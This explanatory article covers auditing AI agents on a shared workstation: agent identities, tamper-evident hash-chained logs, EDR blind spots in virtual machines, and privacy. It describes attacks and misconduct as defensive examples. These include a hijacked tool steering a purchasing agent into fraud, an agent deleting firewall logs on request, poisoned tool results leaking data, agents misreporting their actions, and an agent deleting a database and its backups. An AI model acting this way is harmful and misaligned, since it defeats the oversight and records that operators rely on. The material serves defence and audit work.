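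| With whose approval? | Nobody's; an existing permission covered it | `source`, in the record of the permission decision |
| With what result? | Replaced the file at 14:02:17 | The record of the tool's result |

Cowork spreads these answers over several records. Each one carries a `prompt.id`, so the accountant can collect everything that followed from one of Karl's requests. The accountant should sort the records by time and use Cowork's record numbers only to break ties, because the numbering starts again when a paused session resumes. A repeated or lower number therefore doesn't show that somebody tampered with the log.

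The policy is the hardest field to fill because the list of connected folders and the approval mode cover only part of the rules. The shop would also have to keep dated copies of its settings.

Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that the export's approval field distinguishes actions the user approved, those the user rejected and those that went ahead under existing permissions. If auto mode's approver reviewed the action, the record shows whether it allowed the action, blocked it or failed to decide. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that people who approve requests out of habit undermine the accountability that approval is supposed to provide, so an auditor shouldn't treat a recorded approval as proof that the user understood the action.

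### Why the agent needs its own identity

Suppose Ines's coding agent deletes a branch while running under her account. Her computer and the hosting site both record that Ines did it. If she says it was the agent, nobody can check, so she could also delete a branch herself and blame the agent.

Non-repudiation means having evidence strong enough that whoever acted can't credibly deny it. NIST's *Back to the Future* says that agents undermine non-repudiation when they run commands with a user's authority, and recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. Without that link, a log wouldn't show who gave the agent its task.

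Microsoft's cloud identity service, Entra, can record both the agent that requested access to a service and the account whose access it was using. The agent presents a token when it makes the request. According to Microsoft, one field in the token identifies the agent and another identifies the account.

Logging an agent's actions under its own identity doesn't show who steered it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes an invented company whose purchasing agent has its own trusted identity. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because the agent itself took every action. To find the cause, an investigator would also need to know which tools the agent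 used and what they returned, and the agencies recommend recording both.

### What Windows can distinguish

Microsoft has described several ways to separate an agent's actions from a person's, but they are at different stages.

| Arrangement | How it identifies the agent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's security goals for agents | People can observe all agent actions and tell them from a user's, and Windows can verify them with a tamper-evident log | Stated principles |
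| Agent workspace | The agent acts under its own account | Preview |
| MXC session isolation | Windows attributes everything in the session to a local or Entra identity | Early preview in June 2026; unclear since MXC's general release |
| Agent in the person's own session | Windows can tag the agent's processes and tokens | On Microsoft's developer site, partly in the future tense |
| Entra sign-in logs | Administrators can filter for agents | Available, for sign-ins to online services |

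The agent's separate account is the most solid part of the audit trail. Windows has long been able to record which account started a program or opened a file if an administrator turns that recording on, so an agent with its own account should appear in the logs under its own name. In November 2025, Microsoft said that administrators "will be able to" observe agents with the usual event log tools.

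Ines's coding agent runs in her own session, so identifying its actions depends on the tags instead. Microsoft says that Windows can tag the agent's processes and that Entra "will help" distinguish its actions from hers. She should check that the tags appear in her logs before relying on them.

The tamper-evident log is the least developed part. Microsoft lists it among the principles for securing agents, but in its June 2026 account of session isolation, the company promises "full auditability" without describing such a log.

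Entra's logs work today, but they cover only sign-ins and changes to accounts. They could show that an agent logged in to the shop's email but not that it opened a payroll file on the workstation. Microsoft says Entra records an agent identity's activity under service principals, the type of identity it gives to programs, so an auditor who looked only at users' activity could miss it.

### Four records of one test run

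The agent's harness, the sandbox, the network proxy and the host can each keep a record. The table shows what each record typically contains, though products differ.

| Record | What it contains | What it misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's harness | Prompts, tool calls, approvals and results | What a program does after the agent starts it | Usually any unrestricted program under the user's account |
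| Sandbox | Requests it blocked, and sometimes those it allowed | The purpose of a request; tools outside the sandbox | Whoever controls the program that writes the log |
| Network proxy | Destinations and times of connections | Local actions; the contents of encrypted traffic, unless it decrypts them | Whoever controls the proxy, including an agent with root access if the proxy runs in its virtual machine |
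| Host | Programs started and files opened by each account, if somebody turned on the recording | The purpose of an action; activity inside a virtual machine | An administrator, or malware that controls the kernel |

Suppose Ines's agent runs the shop's tests in a process sandbox, and a tampered test program reads a payroll record from the folder Karl left open, then tries to send the record to an unknown address.

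The harness records that the agent ran the tests and that they passed. The sandbox may record nothing about the file, because Ines's rules didn't forbid reading it. The proxy records a refused connection, which could easily have been a harmless attempt to download a library. The host records that a program under Ines's account opened Karl's file. Someone who compares all four records can work out roughly what happened, but any one alone would be unhelpful or misleading.

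For this reason, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems that check an agent's reports against the system's logs. They also recommend alerts when an agent's stated intentions don't match its behaviour, since an agent may misrepresent what it did. The monitoring systems need to be independent because if the harness and the sandbox both write their logs under Ines's account, one malicious program outside the sandbox could change both logs.

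Anthropic argues that when a poisoned tool result steers an agent into leaking data, the log shows only a successful, authorized request, so there is nothing to find afterwards. In the Cowork leak, only an approved destination was visible at the proxy. Anthropic's conclusion still seems slightly too pessimistic, because a log that included the agent's full commands might have shown an upload with an unfamiliar key. But an investigator would have to know to look for it, and by then the files would already have been leaked. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the agent's model receives them, which a small, fast model can do, though this adds some delay.

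### Detecting changes to the log

A log is poor evidence if the agent can edit it. The agencies' guidance gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and can change files across a company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The guidance recommends running agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

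A hash chain makes tampering detectable if these measures fail. The program that keeps the log computes a value for each record from the record itself and the value before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || record_i)

The notation and the construction are the same as for a TPM's registers, and h_0 is a fixed starting value.

Suppose the log has 500 records, and record 212 shows a program opening Karl's payroll file. If somebody edits that record, its hash no longer matches the stored h_212. They can replace h_212 with the correct value for the edited record, but then h_213 doesn't match, because the logger computed it from the old h_212. To hide the edit, they have to recompute all 289 values from h_212 to h_500.

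That takes a computer a fraction of a second, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can produce a false version in which every value matches. They can also delete the last 20 records, because the remaining records still form a valid chain that ends at h_480.

An auditor can detect either change by comparing the log with a copy of the original h_500. If that copy is stored on the workstation, an attacker who controls the workstation can change it too. Ines could instead send the latest value every hour to an outside service that accepts new values but never lets her computer replace old ones. An attacker could still rewrite entries added since the last value she sent, so sending values more often leaves fewer entries open to tampering.

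The chain also can't restore a deleted record, so somebody has to keep a copy of the log elsewhere. It doesn't verify that records are true either, so if the harness wrongly records that the agent opened nothing outside the project, the chain preserves the false record.

Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a beta that lets Enterprise plan customers retrieve session transcripts from Anthropic's servers. The transcripts include prompts, responses, tool activity and a verified user identity. The beta doesn't cover Claude Code on the web or sessions run through other cloud providers. Storing transcripts on Anthropic's servers should prevent a misdirected agent on the workstation from editing old ones without anyone noticing, but a transcript doesn't show everything a script did after it started.

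### The virtual machine that hid the agent

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their workstations. It monitors running programs, files and network connections, alerts the security team to suspicious behaviour, and can usually stop a program or disconnect the machine from the network.

When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked Anthropic why their endpoint detection and response (EDR) software couldn't monitor activity inside it. The agent ran in a virtual machine that isolated it from the host, so EDR software on the host could detect that the virtual machine was running, but not which commands the agent ran in it. Anthropic lists this lack of visibility among the risks it missed.

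Anthropic let administrators export Cowork's event logs after the fact, which it conceded "is not the same as live monitoring". A security team can use an exported log to find out which files an agent uploaded and which keys to cancel, but not to stop the upload. The PocketOS agent deleted a database and its backups in seconds, so even a log that arrived a minute later would have been too late to prevent the loss.

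Anthropic now describes the export as a real-time stream, so the delay may be mostly gone. The stream still comes from Cowork itself and covers the agent's tool calls. EDR software inside the virtual machine could also detect what a script did once it was running, such as starting an unexpected program. The export only reports activity, so a company that wants to stop an agent needs something else that acts on the stream.

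Moving the agent loop, the file tools and the local MCP servers to the host probably improved visibility, because the host's EDR software can monitor programs there. But shell commands, arguably what a security team most wants to monitor, still run in the guest.

Records of cloud sessions come from Anthropic's servers, so the employer's collector has to be reachable from the public internet. If the collector's address doesn't meet Anthropic's requirements, these records don't arrive, even though the administrator can still save the settings and records from employees' computers can still come in. An administrator who saw the local records could reasonably assume that everything worked. Starting one harmless session of each kind and looking for its records would reveal the problem.

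Live monitoring has limits too. The agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can follow, and recommend systems that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also suggested live monitoring, alerts and a way to interrupt or halt an agent. Live monitoring is easier with process sandboxes and separate accounts than with virtual machines, because the agent's programs remain visible to the host. A company that depends on EDR software might therefore accept the weaker boundary of a sandbox or separate account for some work, or also install monitoring inside the virtual machine.

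### Privacy on a shared machine

A detailed log of Karl's agent could contain his prompts, supplier names and perhaps an employee's salary. A log of Ines's agent could contain a database password from a command. NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in logs, so a log can itself become a sensitive host resource.

By default, current versions of Claude Desktop leave the text of prompts, Claude's responses and the details of tool calls out of Cowork's records. Some older versions include them unless an administrator turns this off. The records still contain the user's email address, the paths of connected folders, and error messages that may repeat part of a request. If a user connects a folder named after an employee's dismissal, anyone who reads the log learns about it.

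Leaving out the content also makes the log less useful. The accountant could see that Karl had connected the invoice folder and that a tool had run successfully, but not which invoice it changed.

Administrators can choose which content to record, so the shop could log tool details, which include file paths and commands, but leave out Karl's prompts and Claude's responses. Commands can contain passwords, so the collector should remove anything that looks like one before storing the record. Cowork sessions that Karl starts on the web or his phone send none of this content, whatever the setting.

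The shop also has to decide who may read the logs. If Ines administers the workstation, she can normally open any logs stored there, including those of Karl's agent. The shop could send the logs to a collector that neither Ines nor Karl controls, and give the accountant access only when there is something to investigate. The people named in the payroll records also have an interest in who can read the logs, although nobody asked them whether an agent could read their data.

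Deleting old records for privacy conflicts with keeping a hash chain, because an auditor can't recompute the chain without them. Building the chain from each record's hash instead of its text can avoid this, since the shop can then delete the text and keep the hash. Someone may still be able to guess a short or predictable record from its hash, so this works best if the program adds a random value to each record before hashing it and deletes that value along with the text.

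Logs can also contain prompt injections. The agencies recommend combining human review with automated analysis, and a company may well use a language model for the automated analysis. If a logged web page contains an attacker's instructions, that model will read them too. After its phishing exercise, Anthropic concluded that attackers can target the tools people use to investigate incidents.

### What auditors should request

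The agencies' guidance is the most specific official advice on auditing agents. It is written for organizations rather than two-person offices, but an auditor anywhere could turn most of its recommendations into requests.

| What to request | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| A register of approved agents, compared with those actually running | Whether an unknown agent is active |
| A history of changes to each agent's identity and permissions | What the agent could do on the date in question |
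| Readable records of tool use, including what the agent retrieved | What it did, and what may have misled it |
| Evidence that agents can't write to logs, and approvals for any deletions | Whether the log is likely to be complete |
| At least one record from outside the agent | Whether the agent's own reports are accurate |
| The rules for when a person must approve an action | Whether people set those rules or left them to the agent |
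| Records of delegated authority, with expiry dates | On whose behalf a helper agent acted |

The guidance is less helpful on how much to keep. It calls for comprehensive logs that cover even an agent's internal reasoning, but warns that such logs grow large and repetitive, making important events hard to find. It recommends storage-efficient methods without specifying any. If storage or reviewers' attention is limited, the shop should prioritize logging actions, approvals and permission changes, because a record of what an agent did is stronger evidence than its explanation of why.

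The agencies also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, Karl's agent should not handle payroll records, however good the log is.

NIST is still working out its own advice. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof, verifiable way, and how to tie those actions back to a person's authorization. The draft invites answers but gives none. NIST has since published a summary of the comments it received, and *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows that it is still collecting more. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

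NIST also plans versions of its standard catalogue of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. Both are still proposed use cases, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, and the only outline released so far covers predictive AI. NIST's general guide to planning logs isn't final either, according to its *Log Management*. Auditors can therefore use the agencies' recommendations now, but they can't yet certify a workstation against a finished NIST standard for agents.
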